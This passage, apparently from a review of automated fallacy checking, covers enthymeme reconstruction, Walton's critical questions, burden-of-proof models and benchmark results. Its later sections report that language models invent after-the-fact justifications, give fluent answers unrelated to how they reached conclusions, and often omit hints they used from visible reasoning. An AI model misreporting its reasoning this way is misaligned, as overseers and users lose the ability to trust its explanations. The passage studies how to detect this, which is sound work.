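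Neither result shows what happens when the argument is sound. MISSCI contains no accurate claims, and its creators warn that performance on such claims is therefore unknown. In preliminary experiments for MISSCIPLUS, language models reported fallacies in 85–99% of false claims and 78–99% of true ones. The prompts asked which fallacy applied, not whether any did. A model prompted for a bad premise can nearly always supply one, as the trivial conditional would suggest. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a prompt that presupposes a fault is a poor design with any model.

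Later work has made it easier to name the fallacy once the premise is known. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) trained small models on artificial examples. The best scored 0.718 on MISSCI, on a measure that averages performance across nine fallacy types, compared with 0.649 for GPT-4 without this training. The test gave the models the fallacious premise, so it did not measure whether they could find it, which is the harder and more useful part of the task.

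Feng and Hunter tested premise-writing on 420 pairs of statements, mostly from short argumentative texts. For the related pairs, they told a language model whether the first statement supported or contradicted the second, and had it write the steps in between. A separate logic program then predicted the relation. Its accuracy rose from 42.6% without these steps to 55.5% with four, where guessing would give about 33%. That gain is modest, given that the language model had been told the answer. The model also wrote no steps for unrelated pairs, which may have made those easier to identify.

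### When the request goes wrong

None of these studies put a drafted premise to the person who made the argument, so we don't know whether step four spares sound arguments in practice.

The most damaging error is to supply a premise that the author never held. If a checker tells readers that the climatologist's argument assumes "experts are always right", a sound argument appears to rest on a silly claim. A drafted premise is suspect if the author rejects it, or if it contains words such as "always" or "anyone" that the author did not use. This error is easy to make, as an example in Pastor and Oostdijk's guidelines shows. Someone does not want the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day, and the guidelines give the missing premise as "Vaccines cause infertility". The weaker premise that the vaccine *might* affect fertility would explain the remark equally well. The guidelines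 also exclude neutral missing premises, because the dataset is for studying persuasion. The dataset would therefore train a model to find contentious premises but not the harmless ones that complete most sound arguments.

A checker can correctly identify what a claim needs and still be wrong about what the person assumed. Glockner and colleagues point out in the MISSCI paper that someone may cite the chloroquine study after skimming it, without knowing that it used cell cultures. That person never assumed anything about cells. It is safer for the checker to write "One way to complete this argument is..." than "The author assumes...". "This holds only if..." would be too strong, because a different premise might also work.

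A checker can also ask for a premise that nobody would dispute, or baffle the author with its question. Hitchcock describes reasoning that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, without being conscious of having left anything out. He concludes that the link between premise and conclusion is often better seen as a rule of inference than as a missing premise. On that view, many sound arguments are complete as they stand. A pointless request wastes the author's time, and it does more harm if readers take an unanswered question as a sign of weakness. The checker should therefore review the premise it has drafted before sending the request, and not ask if most people would accept that premise, as with the climatologist. This again relies on the checker's own judgment, so a checker that distrusts every appeal to authority will still send pointless requests.

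The checker often can't ask the author, who may have written the article years ago or posted under a name that no longer exists. Hitchcock gives this as one reason to look for the argument's assumptions instead of what the arguer had in mind. If the author can't correct the checker's draft of the missing premise, readers may take it for the author's view. A sound argument then looks weaker than it is whenever the draft is worse than what the author would have said. For the comment about Lind, the checker should leave the premise blank and invite the reader to find out who Lind is, since any premise it wrote would be a guess.

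An AI model asked for the missing premise in its own argument will always reply, but it may invent the justification after the fact. In their earlier paper, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), Feng and Hunter had a model write two kinds of additions for the same premise and claim. Helpful additions made the claim follow, while unhelpful ones contradicted it or left it unsupported. The model was following instructions, so this is not evidence of deceit, but it does mean that a model's ability to produce a connecting premise is weak evidence that the premise played any part in reaching the conclusion.

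A checker can test whether a model invented its reasons by asking again in a fresh session and comparing the answers, or by asking the model to defend the opposite conclusion. If the reasons change each time, or the model finds reasons for the other side just as easily, the reasons it gave probably did not produce the answer. The main danger is that an invented reason makes a bad argument pass. For example, a model that relied on the talk-show host could add that the host has "closely followed the research". A sound argument can also be rejected if the model replaces a good reason with an invented one that then fails. The checker should therefore judge the new premise separately and keep the original argument on record. If an invented remark about the climatologist's prizes proved false, the climatologist would still be an expert on sea ice.

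## Choosing the critical questions and deciding who must answer them

Once a checker recognises an argument's scheme, it can use the critical questions that come with that scheme instead of drafting a missing premise. Walton, Reed and Macagno's *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) collects 65 schemes. It traces the method to a 1963 doctoral thesis by Arthur Hastings, who gave each scheme a form for its premises and conclusion and a matching set of critical questions. When one person puts forward an argument that fits a scheme, the argument may fail if the other person asks an appropriate critical question and gets no answer.

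Hastings's method assumes two people in conversation, but a checker often comments on a text whose author will never reply. The checker's developer therefore has to decide which questions to ask, who must answer them, and what happens if nobody does.

### Six questions about an expert

Someone who argues from expert opinion concludes that a claim *A* is plausibly true because *E*, an expert in field *S*, asserts it. In the running example, *S* is sea ice and *A* is the forecast for 2050. Walton and Gordon (2005) explain the six critical questions in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*. The table shows how the questions apply to both arguments.

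| Question | Climatologist | Talk-show host |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is *E* as an expert? | A climatologist has relevant training | No sign of any expertise |
| Field: is *E* an expert in *S*? | Yes, *E* studies sea ice | No sign of it |
| Opinion: what did *E* say that implies *A*? | The forecast itself | The forecast itself |
| Trustworthiness: is *E* honest and objective? | Not stated | Not stated |
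| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Backup evidence: what evidence does *E* have? | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the questions about expertise and field distinguish the two arguments. The last three questions are unanswered in both, so a checker that counted unanswered questions as faults would find three in the sound argument. It would find the same faults in most everyday appeals to experts, since few people who cite an expert add that the expert is honest, has data and agrees with colleagues.

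Bart Verheij, whose work on AI and law Walton and Gordon discuss, thinks a question is redundant if it only asks whether a premise of the scheme is true. Every argument needs true premises, whatever its scheme. By that standard the expertise and field questions are redundant, but they are the most useful ones for a checker. The host's argument omits the premise that the host is an expert, and asking the expertise question reveals the omission.

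The climatologist is unnamed, which is a gap in the argument that the table does not show. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, counts unnamed experts among the most common problems with everyday appeals to expert opinion. A checker can reasonably prompt for the name, which would let a reader look up everything else, but it should not label the argument fallacious because the name is missing.

### Majorities, missing evidence and slippery slopes

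In an argument from popular opinion, the fact that a large majority of some group accepts a claim creates a presumption that the claim is true. The blog post *Arguments from Popular Opinion Scheme (Ad Populum)* (2010) reproduces this scheme from the 2008 book. If nearly everyone on an island says that the last ferry leaves at six, it probably does, but their agreement that the summer ice will be gone by 2050 would hardly be evidence. To tell such cases apart, we can ask how the group would know. An argument with no good answer to this question commits the *ad populum* fallacy. Walton defends a genuine form of the argument in *Appeal to Popular Opinion*, although most logic textbooks class the whole pattern as a fallacy.

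In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has found it to be true. Katzav and Reed (2004), in *On Argumentation Schemes and the Natural Classification of Arguments*, set out Walton's version of the scheme, which includes the premise that if the claim were true, we would normally know it. Their example is a doctor who presumes that a medicine has no serious side effects, because the doctor would have heard of them. This argument is reasonable if the medicine has been through careful trials but fallacious if nobody has tested it, so the question to ask is whether anyone has looked for side effects.

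A slippery slope argument warns that a first step will lead by stages to a disaster. The critical question is what makes each stage follow from the one before. If there are four stages after the first step and each has a 90% chance of following, the first step has a 66% chance of leading to the disaster. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is 6%. A checker should therefore ask about the weakest stage.

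### Whether asking is enough

Philosophers disagree about what a critical question does to an argument before anyone answers it. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes two theories. On the *shifting burden* theory, asking the question obliges the arguer to answer, and the argument fails if no answer comes. On the *backup evidence* theory, the question doesn't affect the argument until the questioner supports it with evidence.

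Neither theory suits every question. Suppose a checker asks whether other experts agree with the climatologist, and the author never replies. Under the shifting burden theory, this defeats a sound argument, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. The backup evidence theory avoids this, but it is too lenient with the commenter who cites "Lind". If the checker asks whether Lind is an expert on sea ice, the argument stands until somebody proves that Lind is not, which is hard to do with only a surname.

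Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, accept that a question defeats an argument until the arguer answers it satisfactorily, but they make answering easy, often requiring no new information. Once the arguer answers, the argument is again presumed to hold, and the questioner must show that the answer is inadequate.

They illustrate this with practical reasoning, in which someone argues from a goal to an action. Calvo Figueras and Agerri take an example from an American election debate, where a speaker argues that the minimum wage ought to be raised because that would make the economy fairer. A standard question is whether there are other ways to reach the goal. On Walton and Godden's account, the speaker could reply, "None that I can think of. Can you?" This reply is enough until the questioner names an alternative, such as a tax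 credit for low earners.

Walton and Godden also observe that people can ask the same question in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, "Are there alternatives?" only probes the argument. In the strong sense, it is rhetorical and implies that there are alternatives, a claim the questioner has to support. A checker has no tone of voice, so a reader may take a probing question for an accusation. A later section covers the experiments on how readers react.

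Walton and Gordon sort the questions by subject instead. Someone who cites an expert assumes that the source is an expert in the right field, said something that implies the claim, and had evidence for it. Asking about any of these points is enough to defeat the argument unless someone answers. But someone who questions the expert's trustworthiness has to bring evidence of bias or dishonesty, and someone who questions whether other experts agree has to say which ones disagree and what they said. This seems fairer than applying one rule to all six questions. If nobody is there to reply, though, a checker could still defeat the climatologist's argument by asking what evidence the forecast rests on.

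### Premises, assumptions and exceptions

Carneades, a mathematical model that Gordon and colleagues also turned into a program, makes this sorting exact. The name comes from a Greek sceptic. The model treats critical questions as extra premises of the argument and distinguishes three types:

- An *ordinary premise* needs support from the start, unless the parties have accepted it.
- An *assumption* holds until somebody questions it, and after that it needs support.
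- An *exception* defeats the argument, but only if somebody establishes it.

For expert opinion, the ordinary premises are that *E* is an expert in the field and that *E* asserts *A*. The assumptions are that *E* is credible and that *A* rests on evidence. The exceptions are that *E* is unreliable and that other experts disagree. Gordon and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever has better access to the evidence. They also point out that producing one instance of unreliable behaviour is easier than proving that none occurred.

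The table shows what silence means for each type, when nobody has offered evidence and nobody has ruled on the point.

| Type | Before anyone asks | After a question with no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| Assumption | Holds | Does not hold |
| Exception | Leaves the argument standing | Leaves the argument standing |

A bare question therefore changes the result only for assumptions.

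In Carneades, an argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold. Even the climatologist's argument would fail a strict version of this test, since the author offers no proof that the person is a climatologist. Courts can be this strict. Under Dutch civil law, as Gordon and colleagues describe it, a plaintiff who claims that there is a contract must bring evidence of the offer and acceptance even if the defendant says nothing. After that, the defendant's continued silence counts as consent. A fallacy checker can be more lenient, because a charge of fallacy concerns the step from the premises to the conclusion. It can accept the author's premises and leave fact-checkers to verify them.

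With that adjustment, the climatologist's argument is defensible, because the text states both ordinary premises, nobody has questioned the assumptions, and nobody has established an exception. The host's argument fails because it depends on the host being an expert, and nothing suggests that the host is one. The argument about Lind lacks the same premise, so Carneades gives the same result. But Lind may well be a sea-ice expert, while a talk-show host probably isn't, so the checker should ask whether Lind is one.

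Suppose the checker asks what evidence the climatologist's forecast rests on. Because this question is about an assumption, the argument stops being defensible until somebody supplies the evidence. If the author can't be reached, it remains indefensible. A checker that asked this question about every appeal to an expert would defeat nearly every appeal whose author is absent, including the sound ones.

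Gordon and colleagues treat the choice between assumption and exception as a policy decision that depends on the setting, so a developer can change it. For an old news article, the question of whether a forecast has evidence behind it should be treated as an exception, so the checker has to show that there is none. In a live exchange it can remain an assumption, because the author can answer in one sentence. It can also remain an assumption when an AI model is defending its own argument, although the model's answers need checking.

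### How much evidence defeats the argument

Even an exception can be too easy to establish. Carneades gives every statement a *proof standard*, which sets how much support it needs. The weakest standard, *scintilla of evidence*, requires only one defensible argument in the statement's favour. If the developer chose it for "other experts disagree", the checker could defeat the climatologist's argument by finding one researcher who expects the ice to last until 2100, and most active fields have a dissenter. Under the stricter *best argument* standard, some argument that experts disagree would have to outrank every defensible argument that they do not.

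Lawyers have a similar dispute about how much evidence it takes to defeat a presumption. Walton and Gordon give the example of American evidence law, which presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrived. On the "bursting bubble" theory, any contrary evidence can defeat the presumption, such as the recipient's word that they check the mail every day and never saw the letter. On the Morgan-McCormick theory, the recipient must show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive. The second theory is the better model for a checker meant to avoid flagging sound arguments, because a program with a search engine can find some weak contrary evidence about almost anything.

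A critic could reply that expert opinion deserves less protection. Walton (2014) discusses the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who argues that "an expert says so" gives weak support at best, and cites evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi considers only the simplest form of the argument and leaves out the other premises. This objection is fair in the case of the climatologist, whose forecast may rest on years of measurements, but it does not show that experts are accurate. If a field has a poor record of forecasts, a checker can present that record as evidence against an appeal to one of its experts.

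### Which question to ask, and when to stop

The checker should first reread the text and discard any question the text already answers. It should then start with the remaining question whose failure would turn the argument into the named fallacy. For Lind, that is the field question. Walton and Gordon likewise suggest that a medical examiner's qualifications are a natural place to begin when the examiner testifies about a DNA match. The checker should stay silent about the climatologist or ask only for a name.

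If the checker has evidence of an exception, it should include that evidence in the question: "Three later studies project that the ice will last until 2100. Does this forecast account for them?" Without such evidence, it should not raise the exception.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Designing Critical Questions for Argumentation Schemes* recommends open-ended questions, each closely paired with one premise, so that the answers allow a graded evaluation of the reasoning. For example, asking "What is Lind's experience with sea ice?" instead of "Is Lind an expert?" invites a fact that a reader can check rather than a plain "yes".

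One question at a time is usually enough. If the author of a sound argument has a 90% chance of answering any given question adequately, one question leaves 10% of sound arguments with a mark against them, and six questions leave 47%, assuming the chances are independent. The 90% is invented, but the share of sound arguments marked rises with every question unless authors always answer well. Walton and Godden see no general duty to ask every question on the list. Whether to ask a question depends partly on how much the claim matters and whether there is a better objection, such as a strong argument for the opposite conclusion.

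Asking no critical questions can also be a mistake. Walton (2014) notes that people tend to give experts too much credit, and that a layperson who questions an expert can look presumptuous. A checker can ask the awkward question for the layperson, provided the text hasn't already answered it.

An adequate answer addresses the question and fits the known facts, but it does not have to prove the conclusion. "Lind has measured the ice there for twenty years" is adequate, while "Everybody trusts Lind" is not, because it replaces expertise with popularity. A flat "Yes, the host is an expert" is harder to handle. Under Walton and Godden's rule, it restores the argument until the questioner shows that it is wrong. A checker that can search may be able to disprove it quickly. One that cannot search should ask for a checkable detail and, if the author gives none, tell readers that the claim of expertise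 is the author's own.

The checker should stop asking questions when either side fails to meet its burden, as Walton and Godden also propose. If the author admits that Lind knows nothing about ice, the argument has failed. If the author answers adequately and the checker has no evidence against the answer, the argument stands. If the author doesn't reply, the checker should report only what is missing, for example that the author didn't say in the comment who Lind is.

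### Overlapping schemes and incomplete lists

These rules assume the checker has found the right scheme, but an argument may fit more than one. Katzav and Reed think the type of an argument should depend on the relation it draws between facts, such as cause and effect, and on the direction in which it runs. They reclassify the doctor's argument on this basis. The medicine passed its trials because it has no severe side effects, so the doctor is reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Only the wording makes the argument look like an appeal to ignorance.

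Katzav and Reed concede that this need not be a problem for Walton, whose conception of argument is pragmatic (concerned with how people use arguments), while theirs is semantic (concerned only with what arguments mean). It need not matter much to a checker either, if both classifications lead to the same doubt. Someone has to look at the quality of the trials whether the question is if they would have revealed severe side effects (under "ignorance") or if the medicine could have passed for some other reason (under "effect to cause").

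Overlap does more harm when it leads to an irrelevant question. There is some evidence that people can apply the schemes consistently. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues wrote guidelines for labelling arguments from the 2016 US presidential debates with Walton's schemes, and their annotators reached substantial agreement. But when Calvo Figueras and Agerri filled in the templates for debate arguments that already had scheme labels, both annotators gave up on nine arguments because they could not see how the argument fitted its label. A checker who cannot see the fit should not force a question from the list.

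The lists are also incomplete. Walton and colleagues count almost thirty schemes in Walton's earlier work and over fifty in another author's, and say that no such list can claim to be exhaustive. The questions within a scheme have gaps too. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that questions from the theory were mostly about relations between premises, while those generated by language models were more often about evidence and also covered the meaning of terms. For example, none of the six expert questions would lead anyone to ask what counts as the ice being "gone".

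Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, reports Walton's view that every defeasible scheme is, in principle, a special case of one pattern: as a rule, if *P* then *Q*; *P*; so presumably *Q*. For an argument that fits no listed scheme, a checker can therefore ask two general questions: what reason is there to accept the rule, and is this case an exception to it? These questions are vaguer than the specialised ones and so harder to answer. A short list may let a fallacy through, but it gives the checker fewer chances to cast doubt on a sound argument.

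### Questions without end

A series of reasonable questions can also wear down a good argument without refuting it. When asked for credentials, the author names the climatologist's institute. The checker then asks whether the institute is reputable, who says so, and why anyone should believe them. Under the shifting burden theory, each new question defeats the argument again, so the argument looks refuted when the author eventually gives up.

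Walton and Godden's rule prevents this by requiring the questioner to produce something new after an adequate answer. A follow-up is still fair if the answer gives a reason for it. If Lind turns out to be a professor of economics, the checker can ask what Lind knows about ice, but it should not ask for proof of the professorship without some reason to doubt it.

The program itself has to limit the number of questions, because a checker can produce them easily but a person has to spend time answering each one. An author who invents a plausible credential will sometimes get past a checker that has no evidence against it. The checker can reduce the damage by showing the answer beside the argument, where a reader who knows Lind can dispute it.

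## Getting a machine to ask and answer critical questions

Rules about who must answer a critical question are of little use unless a program can find the right question and recognise a good answer. In *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025) present a program that attempts both. It identifies an argument's scheme, looks up the scheme's critical questions and answers them without consulting the argument's author. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence built it partly in response to their earlier finding that fallacy classifiers often wrongly flag an argument because it shares vocabulary with fallacies in the training data.

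### A pipeline in two stages

In the first stage, a classifier assigns an argument *x* the scheme *c* with the highest probability, P(*c* | *x*). Each scheme has a fixed list of critical questions, reworded as yes-or-no questions. In the second stage, a model picks the more probable answer *a* to each question *q*, using P(*a* | *q*, *x*). If any answer counts against the argument, the program treats the argument as potential misinformation and shows that question as the explanation.

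In one of Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's examples, someone argues that gun owners should have to pass a background check and get training, much as drivers need a licence. This is an argument from analogy, and the first question for that scheme is whether differences between the two cases undermine the comparison. They answer yes, because driving a car is very different from owning a gun, and that answer alone is enough to mark the argument. This seems harsh, since any two cases differ somehow, and Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence don't name a difference that makes background checks a worse idea for guns than licences are for cars.

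NLAS-CQ is a collection of arguments created to train and test the program. An OpenAI model wrote 4,000 short arguments, using 20 schemes to argue for and against each of 100 topics. Five experts threw out the ones that didn't fit the requested scheme, topic or side, which left 3,566. For ten of the schemes, experts also answered the critical questions and noted the evidence for their answers. This produced 4,687 answers about 1,794 arguments.

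The experts often disagreed about the answers. Their agreement was 0.42 out of a possible 1, even though "possibly yes" counted as the same answer as "yes". So some of the apparent machine errors in this test are probably differences of opinion.

### From textbook arguments to real ones

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a program misses cases or puts them in the wrong class. Their best scheme classifier scored 99.2 on the textbook-style arguments. They then tested it on 100 arguments from broadcast debates.

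| Training | Choosing among 20 schemes | Choosing among 8 groups of schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook arguments only | 1.0 | 31.7 |
| Textbook arguments, then 187 real ones | 2.4 | 44.8 |

The examples make the collapse easy to understand. A textbook argument from waste spells out, in two long premises, that someone who stops working on their appearance will waste their earlier efforts and lose confidence. In the debates, a speaker using the same scheme wants to "embed the successes" achieved so far and concludes that there is still work to do. Nothing in the form of that sentence signals an argument from waste. The classifier had learned what the schemes look like when people or models write them out in full, which speakers rarely do.

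Grouping the schemes helped most. Each group contains schemes with similar critical questions, so confusing two schemes within a group may do little damage. Even so, with a score of 44.8, a checker would often start from the wrong list of questions.

A small model trained for the task again did best on the second stage, scoring 70.7 from the argument alone and 73.9 when it also received the experts' evidence. GPT-4, without special training, scored about 63 with or without the evidence, and the open-weight model Mixtral did much worse. A checker using the small model would probably gain at most those 3.2 points from evidence, because in practice it would have to find the evidence itself.

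### What a wrong answer does to an argument

GPT-4 was also biased towards answering yes, which it did for 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence describe this as a tendency to accept information as valid, but answering yes to a critical question doesn't always favour the argument.

| Question | A wrong "yes" | A wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person cited an expert in this field? | The host passes as an expert, and the fallacy gets through | The climatologist's sound argument looks faulty |
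| Do other experts disagree? | The climatologist's sound argument looks faulty | A poor appeal to a dissenting expert gets through |

A model that says yes too readily will miss fallacies when a yes supports the argument and fault sound arguments when a yes counts against it. The lists in NLAS-CQ mix the two kinds of question. For analogies, a yes to the second question supports the argument, but a yes to the first or third counts against it. A developer could reword the questions so that yes always supports the argument. Such a model would then fault fewer sound arguments but miss more fallacies.

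The specially trained model was more balanced, but it still got more than a quarter of each kind of answer wrong. These errors compound when a single bad answer is enough to mark an argument. Suppose a sound argument has three critical questions and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the argument goes unmarked is 0.75³, or 42%. The program would mark the other 58% of such arguments, which is about the share of scheme-matched arguments that Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged.

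The model's accuracy varied by question. It was wrong more often than right on two of the three questions about analogies, which need good outside evidence. It also did badly at judging whether a generalisation from an example was "strong", a judgement Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence call highly subjective. A checker could leave questions like these for the reader to answer, and answer only those on which it has a good record.

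### The climatologist's argument in the pipeline

If the first stage works, it labels the climatologist's argument about the summer ice "argument from expert opinion". The second stage should then answer yes when asked whether the person is an expert on sea ice, because that is in the text. For the talk-show host it should answer no, which distinguishes the two arguments.

The next questions are harder because the text doesn't show whether other experts agree, yet the model can only answer yes or no. If it answers no, it marks a sound argument based on a guess. The human experts could answer "I'm not sure", and a checker should have that option too. We also don't know how accurate this pipeline is on such questions, because expert opinion is not one of the ten schemes whose questions the human experts answered.

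Suppose the first stage gets the scheme wrong and returns "argument from cause to effect", perhaps because the conclusion predicts an event. One question for that scheme is whether the evidence is strong enough to support the causal generalisation. The argument contains no causal generalisation and cites no evidence for one, so the natural answer is no, and the program marks the argument. A better second stage would not prevent this, because the answer is reasonable and the error is in asking an irrelevant question. The host's argument would get the same question and the same answer, so the program could no longer distinguish the two arguments.

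Some wrong labels still lead to the right result. One is "argument from position to know", which requires the source to have access to the facts but not necessarily expertise. Its first critical question is whether the source is in a position to know, and the climatologist is but the host isn't.

One possible safeguard comes from *R-Debater* (2025), a system for generating debate speeches. It instructs a language model to list every scheme in a speech and give a short reason for each, citing evidence from the speech. If a model had to quote the causal claim in the climatologist's argument, it would find none. It might still invent a reason, but a program can easily check whether quoted words appear in the text.

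### How far newer models change the picture

These scores come from old models, GPT-4 (2023) and a trained classifier based on RoBERTa (2019). Later results for the first stage are more encouraging. Singh and colleagues' classifier often recognised the scheme of a sound argument, even in text that imitated casual online comments, although a model had written that text and there were only eight classes.

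Some evidence also suggests that practice in taking arguments apart improves a model's judgment of them. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct arguments and make the underlying inferences explicit. These models did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models without that training. The results are a good reason to expect progress on the second stage as well, but a developer can't infer from them how often a current model would answer "Do other experts disagree?" correctly.

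### Writing new questions

A model can write critical questions for a particular text instead of looking them up in a list. No list can cover every useful question, and this way the model doesn't need to name the argument's scheme first. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams built systems to do this. Each system read a contribution to a debate and had to produce exactly three questions about it.

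Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation had sorted a large set of reference questions into three classes:

- *Useful*: the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text.
- *Unhelpful*: the question is valid, but the answer is unlikely to challenge any of them.
- *Invalid*: the question cannot be used to challenge an argument in the text.

A system's score was the percentage of its questions that were useful. The best system scored 67.6, or 69 useful questions out of 102. The better of the organisers' two baselines, a language model with a simple prompt, scored 52.9.

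The guidelines give five reasons for calling a question invalid. The table illustrates them with invented questions about the climatologist's argument.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Too general | "Is there any reason to doubt this?" |
| Unrelated to the text | "Should the government subsidise electric cars?" |
| Introduces a new concept | "What will happen to the region's polar bears?" |
| Badly reasoned | "If the ice is disappearing, why is some still there?" |
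| Not critical | "When does the climatologist expect the ice to be gone?" |

Most of these only waste a reader's time. The badly reasoned question is worse, because a reader may mistake it for a real objection.

Systems made particular mistakes on some texts. In one, Hillary Clinton explains why she didn't support a trade agreement but doesn't name it, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, a debate moderator challenges Donald Trump, and many systems wrote questions that pressed Trump further instead of testing what the moderator said. One team fixed the second problem by hiding the speaker's identity and writing questions only from a list of the text's main points. Its system still came last, with a score of 38.2, so avoiding such mistakes doesn't guarantee useful questions.

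### Choosing among the questions

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's system. One model, the Questioner, writes eight candidate questions, four with descriptions of the argumentation schemes in the text and four without. A second model, the Judge, picks the best three. GPT-4o played both roles in the winning entry.

In tests with smaller models, mixing the two prompts worked better than using either alone. With the mixture, 62.4% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 56.5% for the prompt with schemes and 57.7% for the prompt without them. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found a similar pattern across the teams, with schemes tending to make questions more useful but also more alike.

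The Judge was the weak part. In another test with small models, Favero and colleagues compared it with two other ways of choosing three questions from the eight. Of the questions chosen at random, 55.9% were useful, compared with 59.3% of those chosen by the Judge and 93.5% of those chosen by a perfect chooser given each question's score in advance. The Questioner had nearly always written enough good questions, but the Judge often failed to select them.

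Other models have had the same trouble. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, asked language models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, using guidelines based on the human annotators' own. The models' agreement with human judges was never above 0.1, barely better than chance, while the human annotators reached 0.54 with each other. Models did much better when they only had to match a new question to one that a person had already labelled, but a checker reading a new comment has no labelled questions to match against.

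The benchmark also compared how well 11 models write questions without special tuning. On average, just under 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful. That may be a slight underestimate, because the scoring gave no credit to good questions that matched nothing on the list. Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither the 57% nor the winning team's 67.6% should be taken as a limit.

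Half of the questions from two Qwen models fitted one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence the speaker provides for some claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a similar template but was better at choosing the claim to ask about. A checker that relied on such templates would ask almost everyone for evidence and make nearly every short comment look unsupported.

A high score on this task doesn't show that a system treats sound arguments fairly. A question counts as useful if its answer *could* challenge the argument, and most sound arguments could turn out to be wrong. The labels do catch one common mistake, which is asking something the text already answers. Under the instructions for model judges, such a question is unhelpful, so "Is the person an expert on sea ice?" would be unhelpful for the climatologist and useful for the host. But a system in the competition had to write three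 questions for every text, so it could not get credit for deciding that an argument needed none.

### When the arguer is an AI model

In the moral-dilemma test described earlier, the critical questions come from the argument scheme the AI model uses, so its choice of argument determines which objections it must answer. Henselmans and colleagues score each reply separately and then score how well the replies fit together, because a model could defend each point adequately but contradict itself between replies.

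A simpler measure is question coverage, the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, include it in a proposed standard record of an AI system's reasoning, which other programs would consult before storing a claim or acting on a plan. They multiply coverage by a score for identifying the right scheme, so answering every question for the wrong scheme still gives a low score.

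Their worked example is an argument that schools should pay for music programs to improve math results, because children who learn music do better in math. The critical questions include whether family income might explain both the lessons and the scores, and whether tutoring would be cheaper. None of the questions is answered, so the argument's coverage is zero. In the record, the observed difference in scores is provisionally accepted, judgment is withheld on whether music lessons cause it, and only the policy conclusion as stated is rejected. A one-word verdict on the whole argument would have hidden that the observation may be sound.

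The text of the climatologist's argument contains answers to three of the six questions about expert opinion, so its coverage is 50%. The host's contains an answer to one, so its coverage is 17%. The measure ranks the two correctly, but it gives a sound argument only 50% because it omits details that people normally leave unstated.

Coverage becomes less reliable once a model can answer the critical questions. A model defending the host could generate replies stating that the host is well informed, honest, in line with expert opinion and familiar with the data. If each reply counts as an answer, the host's argument has 100% coverage and scores higher than the climatologist's. Chang and Chang propose other checks that should catch this, including a limit on how many premises a system may accept without evidence, but they have not yet tested the scheme. They say it would count against the scheme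 if a single model call filled in the record as well as their staged procedure at a similar cost.

### Whether fluent answers show good reasoning

When a model answers a critical question or supplies a missing premise on request, its fluent response may have nothing to do with how it reached its conclusion. Chang and Chang cite experiments in which models gave the same final answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their written reasoning. They also cite work in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it in their visible reasoning less than half the time.

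*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tests a model's explanation by looking for contradictions. The program breaks the explanation into simple statements, turns some of them into yes-or-no questions, and works out how the model should answer if it is consistent. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the model has to say who is giving. It picks the Sikh guest, although its explanation says that the Jewish guest is giving items. The program then asks whether donating items is giving. To be consistent with its choice, the model should answer no, so a yes reveals a contradiction.

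In a small trial with 20 starting questions, the best version of the program got top marks from human judges for 45% of its follow-up questions and failed to produce a usable question in another 30% of cases. The best method that relied on a language model alone got top marks 38.3% of the time. It failed to produce a usable question far less often, but nearly half of its questions had no potential to reveal a contradiction. Villa and colleagues would rather the program produce no question than a bad one, because a program can detect a missing question more easily. The marks don't measure how many contradictions the questions exposed, and the models used are now old.

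Villa and colleagues caution that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects what produced the answer. A model can be consistently wrong about the host. It can also contradict itself when defending a sound argument, for instance by calling the climatologist's forecast "certain" and later "probable". A checker shouldn't count that contradiction against the forecast, because the fault is in the defence.

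A more direct test is to change the evidence. Chang and Chang suggest removing the evidence that supposedly decided a question to see whether the verdict changes, then rewording the rest to see whether the verdict stays the same. A checker could give a model the climatologist's argument in one session and the host's in another. If the model is equally confident in both forecasts, the climatologist's expertise probably didn't affect its confidence, even if the model explains well why expertise matters. An invented region would make the test more reliable, since the model may already know about a real region's ice from other sources.

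Asking several models to judge the answers adds less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Chang and Chang use a standard approximation: if the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five judges are equivalent to about 1.2. If the host's defender claims that the host trained as a glaciologist, looking up the host's career will probably do more to settle the question than asking four more models how convincing the claim sounds.

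## Giving a graded flag instead of a verdict

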